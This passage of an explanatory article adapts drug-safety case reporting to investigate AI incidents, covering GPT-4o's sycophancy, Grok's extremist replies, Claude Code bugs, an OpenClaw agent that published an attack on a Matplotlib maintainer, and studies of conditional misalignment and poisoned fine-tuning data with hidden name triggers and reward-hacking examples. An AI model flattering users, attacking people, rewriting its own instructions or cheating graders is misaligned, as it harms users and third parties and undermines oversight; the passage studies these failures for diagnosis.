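With a complete log, an AI investigator can see exactly which text was in the context when the agent acted, whereas a doctor has to estimate from a drug's half-life how much remained in the body. But the log may have been deleted or never kept. Ezell and colleagues found that Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered some customers agreements under which they stored nothing by default.

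### Safeguards that were switched off

Developers sometimes test a model without the filters and monitors that protect the public version. Code 4, drug not administered, seems a natural choice for these missing safeguards. The report would list each safeguard and show that it wasn't running.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* shows how useful it could be to give safeguards their own role. OpenAI tested whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorized target. GPT-5.6 Sol, "without production safeguards", did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra never did. The announcement mentions missing safeguards only for Sol. If Astra also ran without them, the whole improvement probably came from the model. If Astra had them, some of the improvement may have come from the safeguards. A row for the safeguards in each test, with a role code, would show whether Astra had them.

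Code 4 has an important weakness when applied to safeguards, though. It in effect clears a drug, since a drug the patient never took can't have poisoned them, but a missing safeguard may be one of the main reasons for the harm. The better medical comparison is a patient who has a stroke after a hospital forgets to give them their anti-clotting drug. An AI report would therefore need to record the omission as an event too, much as a drug report records a medication error. It should also distinguish a safeguard that was off from one that was on but failed, as in EchoLeak.

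### What corresponds to the patient and the dose

The model is a poor match for the patient in a case report. It resembles a patient in that it is always present and its behavior is what went wrong, and the system prompt, tools and user input could be treated as the things it had taken. But a patient has no role code, so nobody could code the model as a suspect, which would benefit its developer. The person who suffered the harm is also a poor match, because the people whose data EchoLeak exposed may never have used the agent.

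The best match for the patient is a single run of the system, meaning one conversation or task with an identifier, a start time and a particular set of parts. The model is one of those parts, the misbehavior is the reaction, and any harm to people is a consequence of the reaction. The match is loose because patients differ in age, genes and illnesses, while thousands of runs may share every part except the user's input. A thousand reports about one bad system prompt would be more like a thousand reports about one contaminated batch of a drug than a thousand independent observations.

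The equivalent of dose differs from one part of an AI system to another. For a tool, it might be the extent of its permissions, and for fine-tuning, the number of training examples. For a model that reasons before it acts, reasoning effort is an obvious choice, since the user or deployer can often adjust it. ARC Prize ran GPT-6 Astra at six levels of effort on each harness. The table shows the scores and the cost of the standard runs.

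| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost, standard | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% |

On the standard harness, more effort generally meant a higher score, except that low effort did worse than none. With the adapter, effort made almost no difference, partly because the scores were already close to 100%. An assessor answering the Naranjo scale's question about dose would say yes for the standard harness and probably no for the adapter. An analyst who measured dose in dollars instead of effort would conclude that a smaller dose worked best on the standard harness, because maximum effort cost the least there and no reasoning cost the most.

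## What have developers found when parts combined to cause misbehavior?

Outsiders can't see many parts of an AI system, but after an embarrassing failure the developer sometimes publishes an account of the causes. Like a drug company's assessment of a case, this account contains facts that nobody else has and comes from an organization with an interest in the conclusion.

None of these developers used role codes. The tables below apply ICH's definitions to what the developers and others wrote. "Guess" marks a role that nobody stated or clearly implied.

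### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On April 24 and 25, 2025, OpenAI rolled out an update to GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. On the night of April 27, OpenAI edited the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

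In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), posted on April 29, OpenAI attributed the model's sycophancy to focusing too much on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), posted on May 2, describes a combination of causes instead. Among other changes, the GPT-4o update was meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. OpenAI's "early assessment" was that each change had looked beneficial by itself but may have contributed to the sycophancy when combined with the rest.

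In fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. How much each signal counts affects what the model learns. OpenAI's update added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favor agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

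The combined effect could be an interaction or a simple sum, depending on what one measures. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three changes weakens the check on sycophancy by 30 points, and that users notice sycophancy only after the check has lost 80. One or two changes would have no visible effect, but all three would make the model noticeably sycophantic. Someone measuring behavior would find a strong interaction, even though the changes' effects on the reward signal simply add up.

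The claim that each change looked beneficial is also weaker than it sounds, because OpenAI had no pre-launch evaluation that tracked sycophancy. A change could have passed every test and still have made the model sycophantic on its own. The other tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it, though people often like being flattered. A few expert testers thought the behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched anyway. OpenAI gave no measurements of sycophancy for any single change, and without them nobody can calculate how much sycophancy to expect from the combination.

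The rollback was a dechallenge for the update as a whole, but it removed every change at once. OpenAI had also tried to correct the problem the night before with the new system prompt, much as the epilepsy patient's doctors gave her a steroid while stopping lamotrigine.

| Part | Role | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Concomitant | Guess: OpenAI describes these updates as new fine-tuning |
| Thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal | Interacting | OpenAI's early assessment |
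| Fresher data | Interacting | OpenAI's early assessment, with no mechanism |
| Memory | Interacting | OpenAI's early assessment; it saw memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but had no evidence of a broad effect |
| Original system prompt | Concomitant | Guess |
| Edited system prompt | Narrative only | It treated the problem |

A report with a single row for fine-tuning would hide most of this, since that row would include the reward signal and probably the fresher data. No code fits the primary reward signal well, because it protected against the reaction until the other changes weakened it.

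### The goblins

OpenAI traced a more trivial problem more thoroughly. Starting with GPT-5.1 in November 2025, its models developed a habit of mentioning goblins and gremlins. According to The Deep Feed (2026), use of "goblin" rose 175% after that launch. By GPT-5.4, 66.7% of goblin mentions came from the 2.5% of traffic where users had selected the "Nerdy" personality. Goblin mentions were therefore about 78 times as common in Nerdy traffic as in the rest.

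Some of that difference could come from the users, if people who choose a nerdy chatbot also talk more about fantasy games. But the personality's own system prompt asked for playful language, so the prompt was an obvious suspect. OpenAI then compared training outputs with and without the creature words. Gizmodo reports that one reward signal, meant to reinforce the Nerdy style, gave higher scores to the outputs with creatures. The habit spread to other conversations when outputs containing it entered later training data.

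OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, and mentions fell. They rose again with GPT-5.5, which never had that personality but had started training before anyone found the cause. The system prompt and the fine-tuning are both suspects for GPT-5.4, while the fine-tuning is the suspect for GPT-5.5 and the old prompt belongs in that model's history. An investigator who stopped after the successful dechallenge of GPT-5.4 would have blamed the prompt and missed the role of training.

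### Grok in May 2025

Grok's "white genocide" replies had a much simpler cause. Someone made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 AM Pacific time on May 14, according to an xAI statement quoted by Gizmodo. An xAI employee had directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic", according to the company's explanation in Newsday (2025). Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) adds that the change bypassed xAI's code review and that xAI reversed it.

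The system prompt is the only suspect, and the other parts are concomitants. The timing is precise, the mechanism is obvious and the company removed the cause. On the WHO-UMC scale this would be at least "probable", assuming that the replies stopped when xAI restored the prompt. The employee doesn't get a row, just as a pharmacist who dispenses the wrong drug doesn't. The unauthorized edit should be listed among the events, as a medication error would be.

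An instruction about a single political topic should not by itself make a bot raise that topic with people who ask about something else. Either the instruction was very badly worded, or some other feature of the system made Grok apply it too widely. The second possibility would be an interaction between the instruction and that feature, but xAI blamed only the prompt.

### Grok in July 2025

On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reproduces much of xAI's explanation. At about 11 PM Pacific time on July 7, an update to code upstream of the bot added outdated instructions for interpreting users' posts, and it was live for 16 hours.

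To find the harmful wording, xAI ran "multiple ablations and experiments". An ablation removes or replaces one part, here a line of the prompt, while the rest stays the same. xAI blamed three instructions:

- to tell it like it is and not fear offending people who are politically correct
- to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in the reply
- to reply like a human, keep the post engaging and not repeat information

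According to xAI, these lines led Grok to ignore its core values in order to be engaging, and to reinforce whatever views users had already expressed in the thread, including hate speech.

The instruction to reflect a post's tone seems to have interacted with the extremist posts in the thread. The instruction would do no harm in a thread about gardening, and a bot without it would be more likely to object to extremist posts or refuse, but a bot given both joins in. In Horn and Hansten's terms for drugs, the instruction would be the precipitant, because it changed the effect of the posts, as valproic acid changes the effect of a dose of lamotrigine. But this can't be the whole explanation, since Engadget also reports some Nazi references that nobody had prompted.

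xAI's evidence is better than OpenAI's in the sycophancy case, because xAI tested individual lines. It is hard to judge how much better, because the explanation contains no rates. The three lines may have been harmful only together, or each may have been harmful alone.

Another suspect was a line xAI had added on July 6 to the prompt it publishes on GitHub, saying that Grok should not shy away from "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated. The Wall Street Journal's *Why xAI's Grok Went Rogue* found from the GitHub logs that xAI removed the line on the night of July 8. Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, points to this line and concludes that Grok's training and the material it draws on probably played a role too. The line is not among the three instructions xAI blamed. Perhaps xAI tested it and found it harmless, or perhaps it tested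 only the outdated instructions. Since both sets of instructions appeared within two days and xAI acted against both soon after the outburst, timing can't separate their effects.

KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes xAI's further claim that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". This is true in that the update changed no weights. But an ablation of prompt lines keeps the model fixed, so it can't show whether another model would have responded to the same instructions by praising Hitler. Elon Musk, who owns xAI, wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts", which sounds at least partly like a complaint about its training. A drug report could record both opinions in the matrix, each with its source.

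| Part | Role | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | Concomitant | xAI, which called the cause independent of the model |
| Fine-tuning | Suspect | Guess, from Musk's remark and Czopek's article |
| Outdated instructions | Interacting | xAI, after ablations |
| Line added on July 6 | Suspect | Czopek, but not xAI |
| Scaffold | Suspect | xAI, which called the code update the root cause |
| Earlier posts in the thread | Narrative only | xAI; the wording is different every time |

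The scaffold's role is debatable. As far as xAI has explained, the code did harm only by delivering the wrong instructions. ICH's rule for a pharmacy mix-up would class the code update as an event and the scaffold as a concomitant. One-off text such as the thread posts isn't assigned a role, so only the outdated instructions are coded as interacting, just as a sedative would be if a patient took it with alcohol.

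### Anthropic's quality problems

Two accounts from Anthropic concern poor performance rather than dangerous behavior, but they are unusually detailed. In August and September 2025, users complained that Claude had become worse. InfoQ (2025) summarizes the three overlapping bugs that Anthropic found:

| Bug | Models | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Requests went to servers with the wrong context settings | Sonnet 4 | 16% of requests in the worst hour, on August 31 |
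| A misconfigured server corrupted the output | Opus 4.1, Opus 4, Sonnet 4 | August 25–28 for Opus, August 25 to September 2 for Sonnet |
| A compiler fault interfered with the choice of the next word | Haiku 3.5 | Almost two weeks |

Each bug had different symptoms on different platforms, so the complaints "didn't point to any single cause". The bugs were in the servers and software that run the model, not in the weights, system prompt, scaffold or tools, so these servers and software need their own row. The drug equivalent is a manufacturing defect, where the formula is right but one batch is bad. Users rarely know which hardware handled their request, so only the developer could fill in that row.

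The three bugs were mostly separate causes that happened to coincide, but the routing error involved an interaction. Anthropic dated the error to August 5, when it affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On August 29, a routine change in how the company spread requests across servers made it far more common. If the change would have misrouted nothing with a correctly working router, adding the separate effects of the error and the change gives an expected rate of 0.8%. The actual rate reached 16% in the worst hour. These figures count misrouted requests, not bad answers.

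In April 2026 Anthropic explained another run of complaints, this time about Claude Code, its coding agent, and two related products. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* again finds three causes:

| Change | In effect | Part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort, from high to medium | March 4 to April 7 | Scaffold | Users found Claude Code less intelligent |
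| Deletion of old reasoning from idle sessions | March 26 to April 10 | Scaffold | A bug made Claude forgetful and repetitive |
| Strict limits on the length of replies | April 16 to April 20 | System prompt | Coding quality fell, by 3% in one evaluation |

Anthropic found that developers who connected directly to the same models, with the same weights, had no such problems. This is strong evidence for classing the two scaffold changes as suspect and the models as concomitant.

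Lower effort and missing reasoning overlapped for 12 days, from March 26 to April 7. The two could plausibly have made each other worse, since Claude was reasoning less and also losing its earlier reasoning, but Anthropic reports no test of this. The length limits began six days after the bug fix, so they can't have combined with either of the other two.

The bug took effect only when the faulty code ran in a session that had sat idle for an hour. Anthropic wanted to delete old reasoning once after that hour, to save money for users who returned to an old session, but the scaffold deleted it again at every later turn. Reading the code is enough to establish that both conditions were necessary, without statistics.

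Anthropic had also changed how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, including those in which staff tried to reproduce it. This change and an unrelated internal experiment helped delay the diagnosis by more than a week. The display change resembles an antidote that some patients happen to be taking. A report that listed only the parts suspected of causing harm would omit it, although it explains why the same faulty code had no effect in many sessions.

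The length limits are harder to classify. Anthropic had told Claude to write at most 25 words between tool calls and usually at most 100 in a final reply. Weeks of testing had shown no decline. After the complaints, staff removed prompt lines one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed the 3% drop. Anthropic says the line setting these limits was harmful "in combination with other prompt changes", which makes its role interacting. But Anthropic doesn't name the other changes or give a result for the length limits without them. The test is evidence that the line was harmful in that prompt, but it doesn't show whether the line would also have been harmful alone.

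### The agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of the Python charting library Matplotlib, rejected a code change from an AI agent named MJ Rathbun. Matplotlib requires a human to be involved in new contributions, and the maintainers had reserved this task for beginners. The agent responded with an 1,100-word blog post attacking Shambaugh by name. The agent's operator, rather than a company, eventually explained the setup, and Shambaugh did much of the investigating himself.

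The agent, MJ Rathbun, ran on OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* explains that an OpenClaw agent starts every session by reading SOUL.md, a file that describes its personality. The file works like a system prompt, except that the agent can rewrite it. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* shows that MJ Rathbun's file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions, not to stand down and to champion free speech. It also told the agent not to be an asshole. Nothing in the file asked for an attack or resembled a jailbreak.

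In a statement, the anonymous operator claimed to have supervised the agent very little. When the agent reported a comment on its work, the operator usually replied "you respond, dont ask me". The operator denied ordering or reviewing the attack. In one clause, the operator literally admits to telling the agent what to say, but a "not" is probably missing. The statement seems genuine, since its author had access to the agent's GitHub account, according to an *MIT Technology Review* article that Método Viral reposted.

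Shambaugh also analyzed the agent's public activity. The attack came eight hours into 59 hours of continuous activity, at regular intervals day and night, which suggests that no human was typing. But a human could still have instructed the agent during those hours. Shambaugh estimated a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved the attack, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an agent.

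Even if the agent acted alone, it is unclear who wrote its personality file. The misspelled lines look human-written, while others look machine-written. The operator didn't know when "Don't stand down" and the free speech line were added or changed. The agent also spent time early on using Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and may have picked up ideas there. Shambaugh thinks the operator wrote some lines and the agent added others.

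The biggest gap in the evidence is which model was running. The operator switched between several models from several providers so that no company could see everything the agent did. The choice of model matters because models behave differently in the same scaffold. In Hugging Face's *I Let a Lobster Run My Jetson*, a user found that Claude took initiative in OpenClaw, while OpenAI's Codex kept asking for permission. That is one person's experience, but a model that asked first might at least have shown the operator a draft.

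| Part | Role | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Suspect | Guess: nobody has publicly identified which one wrote the post |
| Personality file | Interacting | Shambaugh, who thinks it shaped the response to his rejection |
| Scaffold | Suspect | Guess: it let the agent rewrite its own personality and work for days unattended |
| GitHub and blog access | Suspect | Guess: the agent needed them to publish the attack |
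| Operator's messages | Suspect | Shambaugh, who gives 20% odds that the operator was behind the attack |
| Review before publication | Not administered | The operator's statement |

Shambaugh's rejection of the code goes in the narrative. It set off the attack, but giving it a role alongside the suspects would make a routine decision look like a fault. Listing the tool as a suspect is also doubtful, because almost any online harm requires internet access. If that alone makes a tool a suspect, an analyst will learn very little from the label.

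This case has the weakest evidence, with no dechallenge, no ablation and no log of the agent's private steps, so for now the table mostly lists plausible suspicions. Someone could still run the same exchange with the default personality file, or with several models. If attacks occurred only when this file was combined with certain models, that would be an interaction.

### An interaction, or several causes at once?

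To show an interaction, an investigator needs to know what happens with each part alone as well as with both. Few of these accounts contain all of that information:

| Case | Parts the account blames | What is missing | Interaction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Several training changes, perhaps memory | Sycophancy after each change alone | Suggested, but untested |
| Goblins | Reward signal, personality prompt | The prompt's effect without that signal | Unclear |
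| Grok, May 2025 | System prompt | Why the topic spread to unrelated conversations | None shown |
| Grok, July 2025 | Outdated instructions, code, earlier posts | Rates, and a comparison with another model | Plausible |
| Claude, 2025 | Servers and their software | Effect on the quality of answers | Yes, in the routing error |
| Claude Code, 2026 | Scaffold, system prompt | The other prompt changes | Yes, in the deletion bug |
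| Matplotlib | Personality file, operator's supervision | The model's name, a full log | Unknown |

The two clearest interactions are between pieces of ordinary software, where engineers can follow each step. Interactions that involve a model's response to text or training, as with GPT-4o and Grok, matter most for alignment but are harder to establish, because nobody can determine the outcome by reading the code.

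Most of the investigations also began with whatever had changed recently. This is efficient, but it makes investigators less likely to suspect the parts that stayed the same. Like the epilepsy patient's valproic acid, a model that has been in service for months can be overlooked when a new instruction exposes a weakness in it. xAI's July 2025 statement about Grok has this problem because its published tests varied the instructions but not the model.

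Anthropic tested the length limits on two models, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. The line setting the limits lowered both models' scores by 3%, so there is no sign that the damage depended on the model.

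## How can the role of a part be tested?

Software can face the same situation more than once, so Anthropic could run its evaluation with and without the length limits, and on two models. A replay runs a recorded situation again, often many times. It lets an AI developer do roughly what was impossible for the epilepsy patient, who could not repeat her three weeks on lamotrigine a hundred times, half of them without valproic acid. Together with ablations like those xAI ran on Grok's prompt, replays can provide measurements that support or overturn an opinion about a part's role.

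### From the log to the first ablation

An investigator should first save the log and the exact version of every part, including the full prompts, the tool descriptions, everything the tools returned, and settings such as how randomly the model chooses its words. The agent's outputs alone are often not enough. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected 220 failed runs of agent systems and had experts mark the step responsible for each failure. An AI judge identified the right step in 30% of cases with the full log, and in 17% without the inputs and the description of the system.

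A good archive also helps a developer look for similar cases. In four cybersecurity tests, a misconfiguration gave Claude real internet access, although its instructions described a simulation with no internet access. Anthropic then scanned its stored transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no other case as severe.

The next step is to replay the unchanged setup. A model chooses its words partly at random, so the same input can lead to different behavior, and the replays measure how often each behavior occurs. If a behavior occurs in 1% of runs, 100 replays have a 37% chance of missing it. The checklist for misalignment research in *Position* (2026) recommends running each prompt several times independently and reporting how much the results vary. It also calls for two to five other possible explanations of the behavior, such as role-play or confusion.

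Then the investigator changes one part and replays the case again. A tool or a line of the system prompt can be removed, but a model has to be replaced with another. The investigator has to compare the new replays with replays of the unchanged setup, not with the original run, which is being investigated because it went wrong. If a behavior occurs in 10% of runs, a single run after a part is removed won't show it about 90% of the time, even if that part had nothing to do with the behavior.

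Finally, the investigator restores the part and checks whether the behavior returns. Removing and restoring a part correspond to dechallenge and rechallenge, except that in a secure sandbox the investigator can repeat the test at will without harming anyone. Since each replay starts afresh, restoring the part mainly guards against coincidences, such as a tool's provider changing its service between two batches of replays.

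### Changing two parts together

Suppose, in an invented example, that an online shop updates both the model and the system prompt of its support assistant in the same week. The assistant then refunds an order that never existed. The shop replays the customer's complaint 100 times with each combination of model and prompt and counts the false refunds:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1% | 3% |
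| New model | 2% | 40% |

Ablation alone is confusing. Restoring the old prompt cuts the rate from 40% to 2%, a fall of 38 points. Restoring the old model instead cuts it to 3%, a fall of 37 points. Each test makes one part look responsible for almost the whole problem, but the two falls add up to 75 points, while the rate rose by only 39.

Tests before the launch could have misled the shop in the opposite direction. The new model alone adds 1 point and the new prompt alone adds 2, so a shop that tested each separately would probably have approved both.

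The interaction effect resolves this. It is the rate with both updates, minus the rates with each one alone, plus the original rate, which the two subtracted figures both include:

- interaction effect = 40 − 2 − 3 + 1 = 36 points

Almost all of the 39-point rise therefore comes from the combination. The additive baseline is 4% and the multiplicative baseline is 6%, both far below 40%, so the choice between them hardly matters here, although it decided the result for some pairs of drugs.

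With 100 replays per cell, the 95% interval for the interaction is roughly 25 to 47 points, so chance is not a plausible explanation. The small rates are much less certain. One false refund in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 0.2% to 5.4%, and three with 1.0% to 8.5%, so the shop can't conclude that the new prompt does any harm with the old model. It would need nearly 800 replays per cell to reliably detect a difference between 1% and 3%.

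These four cells are much better evidence than the four groups of drug reports, because the shop knows how many runs went well and chose which parts each run got.

The result supports coding both the model and the prompt as interacting, but it doesn't show which is at fault. Restoring either one would nearly end the false refunds, and the prompt is easier to change. The rates apply only to this complaint, and other customers' messages might produce different ones.

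### Sharing out the blame

A manager may prefer one number per part, and the usual choice is the Shapley value from game theory. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025) traces it to a 1953 rule for dividing the proceeds of cooperation fairly. An analyst calculates it by introducing the parts one at a time in every possible order and averaging each part's contribution across those orders.

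The shop has only two possible orders:

| Order | Rate at each stage | Model adds | Prompt adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model, then prompt | 1%, 2%, 40% | 1 point | 38 points |
| Prompt, then model | 1%, 3%, 40% | 37 points | 2 points |
| Average (Shapley value) | | 19 points | 20 points |

The values always add up to the total change, here 39 points, and treat the parts evenly. If the model and the prompt came from different companies that had to share the cost of the refunds, 19 to 20 might be a reasonable split.

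As a description of what happened, the split is misleading. A second invented shop gets the same Shapley values without any interaction:

| | First shop | Second shop |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts old | 1% | 1% |
| New model only | 2% | 20% |
| New prompt only | 3% | 21% |
| Both parts new | 40% | 40% |
| Shapley value of the model | 19 points | 19 points |
| Shapley value of the prompt | 20 points | 20 points |
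| Interaction effect | 36 points | 0 points |

Restoring the old prompt would nearly eliminate the problem at the first shop, but the second would still have false refunds in 20% of runs. A reader can't tell from the Shapley values alone which situation applies, so a case report should include the rates for all four cells.

Researchers have used this method on real agents, though mostly to explain success. *Who's the MVP?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents CapaBench, a test with more than 1,500 tasks. The researchers divide an agent into four modules (planning, reasoning, action and reflection), each run by a language model. At first, a weak model, Llama 3 8B, runs every module. They then substitute a stronger model in every possible set of modules, 16 combinations in all, and repeat this for nine models.

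Some of the results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 250 algebra problems:

| Modules run by Claude | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| None | 21.6% |
| Planning | 18.4% |
| Planning and reflection | 21.2% |
| Planning and action | 63.2% |
| Planning, reasoning and action | 78.0% |

Across algebra and geometry combined, Claude's Shapley values were 44.2 points for action, 13.1 for reasoning, 4.2 for reflection and 3.8 for planning. Planning's average contribution was positive even though a better planner alone slightly lowered the algebra score. That drop was only eight problems and may be chance, but it's also plausible that a plan is of little use to an agent that can't carry it out.

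The values also depend on the starting model, and they changed when Yang and colleagues repeated the robot tasks with GPT-3.5 Turbo in place of Llama. For the reasoning module, 92% of pairs of models kept their order, but for reflection only 58% did, when chance alone would give about 50%.

### More than two parts

Two parts with two settings each make four cells, and every further part doubles the number. Six parts, such as the base model, fine-tuning, system prompt, scaffold, tools and user input, make 64 cells. With 100 replays in each cell, the investigator needs 6,400 runs. With the full grid, the investigator can measure the effects of all six parts, the 15 pairs and the 42 larger combinations.

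Most investigators don't need to run all 64 cells. They can run only the 32 in which an even number of parts have their new setting. This half of the grid still measures the effect of every single part and every pair, assuming that combinations of four or more parts have no additional effect. A well-chosen quarter of the grid, 16 cells, still measures the effects of single parts but can't separate the effects of some pairs from those of others.

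When a setup has already failed, it is often quicker to start there and restore one part at a time. This takes seven cells, one for the failed setup and six with a single part restored. If only the model and the prompt make a difference, an eighth cell with both restored completes the two-by-two comparison between them, and the other 56 of the 64 possible cells aren't needed.

Removing one part at a time fails as a test when either of two parts is enough to cause the behavior. If two lines of a prompt both encourage false refunds, removing one changes nothing because the other is still there, so neither line seems to have an effect. A sensible check is to remove all the parts that seemed to have no effect at the same time and see whether the behavior continues.

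Liu (2026), in *More Is Not Always Better*, tested all 32 combinations of five scaffold elements on questions that require facts from several documents. The elements were planning instructions, tools, memory, instructions to reason step by step, and a prompt for the agent to check its own work. With Llama 3.1 8B, an agent with only tools averaged 0.233 out of 1 over ten repeats, and an agent with all five elements averaged 0.177.

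Whether an element helped could depend on the model:

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Tools only | 0.284 | 0.369 |
| Tools and self-checking | 0.212 | 0.441 |

Self-checking lowered the small model's score by 0.072 and raised the large model's by the same amount, so the interaction effect is 0.144. These figures come from single runs of 100 questions. Over ten repeats, self-checking lowered the small model's score by 0.040.

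Liu also found that adding the five separate effects accounted for 92% of the variation among the small model's 32 scores, and predicted left-out scores better than a formula that included all ten pairwise interactions. This is weak evidence that interactions are unimportant, because one element, tools, accounted for most of the variation, and 32 scores are too few to estimate ten interactions well. The scores measure how well agents answer questions, and a rare kind of misbehavior could depend much more on particular combinations.

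### Fine-tuned models that misbehave only under certain prompts

Fine-tuning and prompts provide some of the best evidence that such combinations exist. If a developer trains a model to write insecure code without warning the user, the model may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice, though its training covered neither. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. One proposed remedy is to mix the bad training data with plenty of harmless data.

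Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, found that this can hide the problem instead of removing it. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversation. They then asked general questions, such as how to make a quick buck, with and without a system prompt telling the model to format its answer as a piece of Python code. The table gives the share of misaligned answers:

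| Model | Insecure code in training | No system prompt | Coding prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 20% | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o | 90% | Under 0.4% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20% | Under 2.1% | 31.2% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | Under 2.1% | 43.3% |

Both the fine-tuning and the coding prompt should have the interacting role. Removing the prompt, which only specifies a format, would stop the misbehavior, but the rate of misbehavior also rose with the share of insecure code. An investigator who only tested removing the prompt might blame it and miss the effect of the fine-tuning.

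The trigger can be even harder to notice. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions, but when they changed "I feel bored on a road trip" to "I feel bored on a fishing trip", 8.7% of its answers were misaligned. This behavior would be very hard to reproduce from a report that left out the user's exact words.

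Models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of good behavior could still be misaligned when a prompt resembled code. To ablate the bad data, the developer therefore has to retrain the model without it rather than add good data afterward. Each cell of the grid then takes far more compute than a batch of replays with a different prompt.

Training data can cause misalignment without being bad. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned several models on behavior that was appropriate in its own context, then tested them where the same behavior was wrong. In tests about gender equality, misalignment rose from 0.6–3.4% before fine-tuning to 29.2–51.1% afterwards.

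### Clean data that strengthens poisoned data

Interactions can also occur within the fine-tuning data. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that harmless examples can activate harmful ones that had little effect alone.

Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to answer only in German, and had it continue lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The resulting 5,000 lists contained no German. A fresh copy of the model can sometimes pick up a trait from such data even when the trait doesn't appear in it, but a copy fine-tuned on these lists never answered in German. They then added 100,000 similar lists that the ordinary model had written for other users. A copy trained on the mixture answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned someone else or nobody.

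Further experiments ruled out several simpler explanations. Training on the poisoned lists alone, for as many steps as the mixture required, produced no German. Using 20 times as many poisoned lists, without clean ones, produced German in at most 4% of answers. Removing the names from all the data reduced the rate to zero in all nine versions tested. The German answers therefore depended on the poisoned lists, the clean lists and the name.

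Their explanation is a problem of confounding. In the poisoned data, Michael and the number task always appear together, so training can link German to the task instead of the name. Ordinary questions don't involve the task, and the link has no visible effect. The clean lists contain the task without German, which leaves the name as the better predictor. Clarke and colleagues express this in a formula for L, the share of the trait that appears when an ordinary question includes the name:

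- L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + qn))

Here p is the number of poisoned examples, n is the number of clean ones, and q is the similarity of the clean task to the poisoned one, from 0 to 1. The constants a and c represent how hard it is for training to link the trait to the task and to the name, respectively. If a is 50 and c is 1,500, L is 3% with 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% after adding 100,000 clean examples of the same kind. The constants are illustrative, so the closeness to the real 72% is not evidence for the formula, but the formula does show how clean data could have such a large effect.

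The experiment on misalignment is more worrying, although the effect is smaller. In the poisoned examples, an assistant cheated to pass a grading test under a system prompt that set passing as the only goal. Developers sometimes use such a prompt, called an inoculation prompt, so that the model links the cheating to the prompt and behaves well without it. The clean examples were the model's own honest answers under a normal prompt.

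| Training data | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| None (original model) | 4.3% |
| 970 examples, all poisoned | 6.7% |
| 970 examples, 20% poisoned | 15.7% |

The last model had seen a fifth as many poisoned examples as the one above it but gave misaligned answers more than twice as often. Under a normal prompt, only 4.5% of its answers were misaligned. The clean data had to resemble the poisoned data to have the full effect. The misalignment rate was 9.7% when the clean data was general instructions and 6.0% when it was math word problems.

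Apart from a small image classifier, the experiments used poisoned data that the researchers built themselves and two small models. Clean data is not always necessary, since one of the two models, Gemma 3 4B, learned to answer Michael in German from 50,000 or more poisoned lists alone. The misalignment rates are the peak rates from each training run, so they may be somewhat too high.

Even so, the results are evidence against testing each batch of training data separately. OpenAI took a similar approach with its sycophantic GPT-4o update, judging each change to be beneficial on its own. The results also fit the role codes oddly, because the clean data would get the interacting role even though nothing is wrong with any example in it.

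### Finding the step to replay

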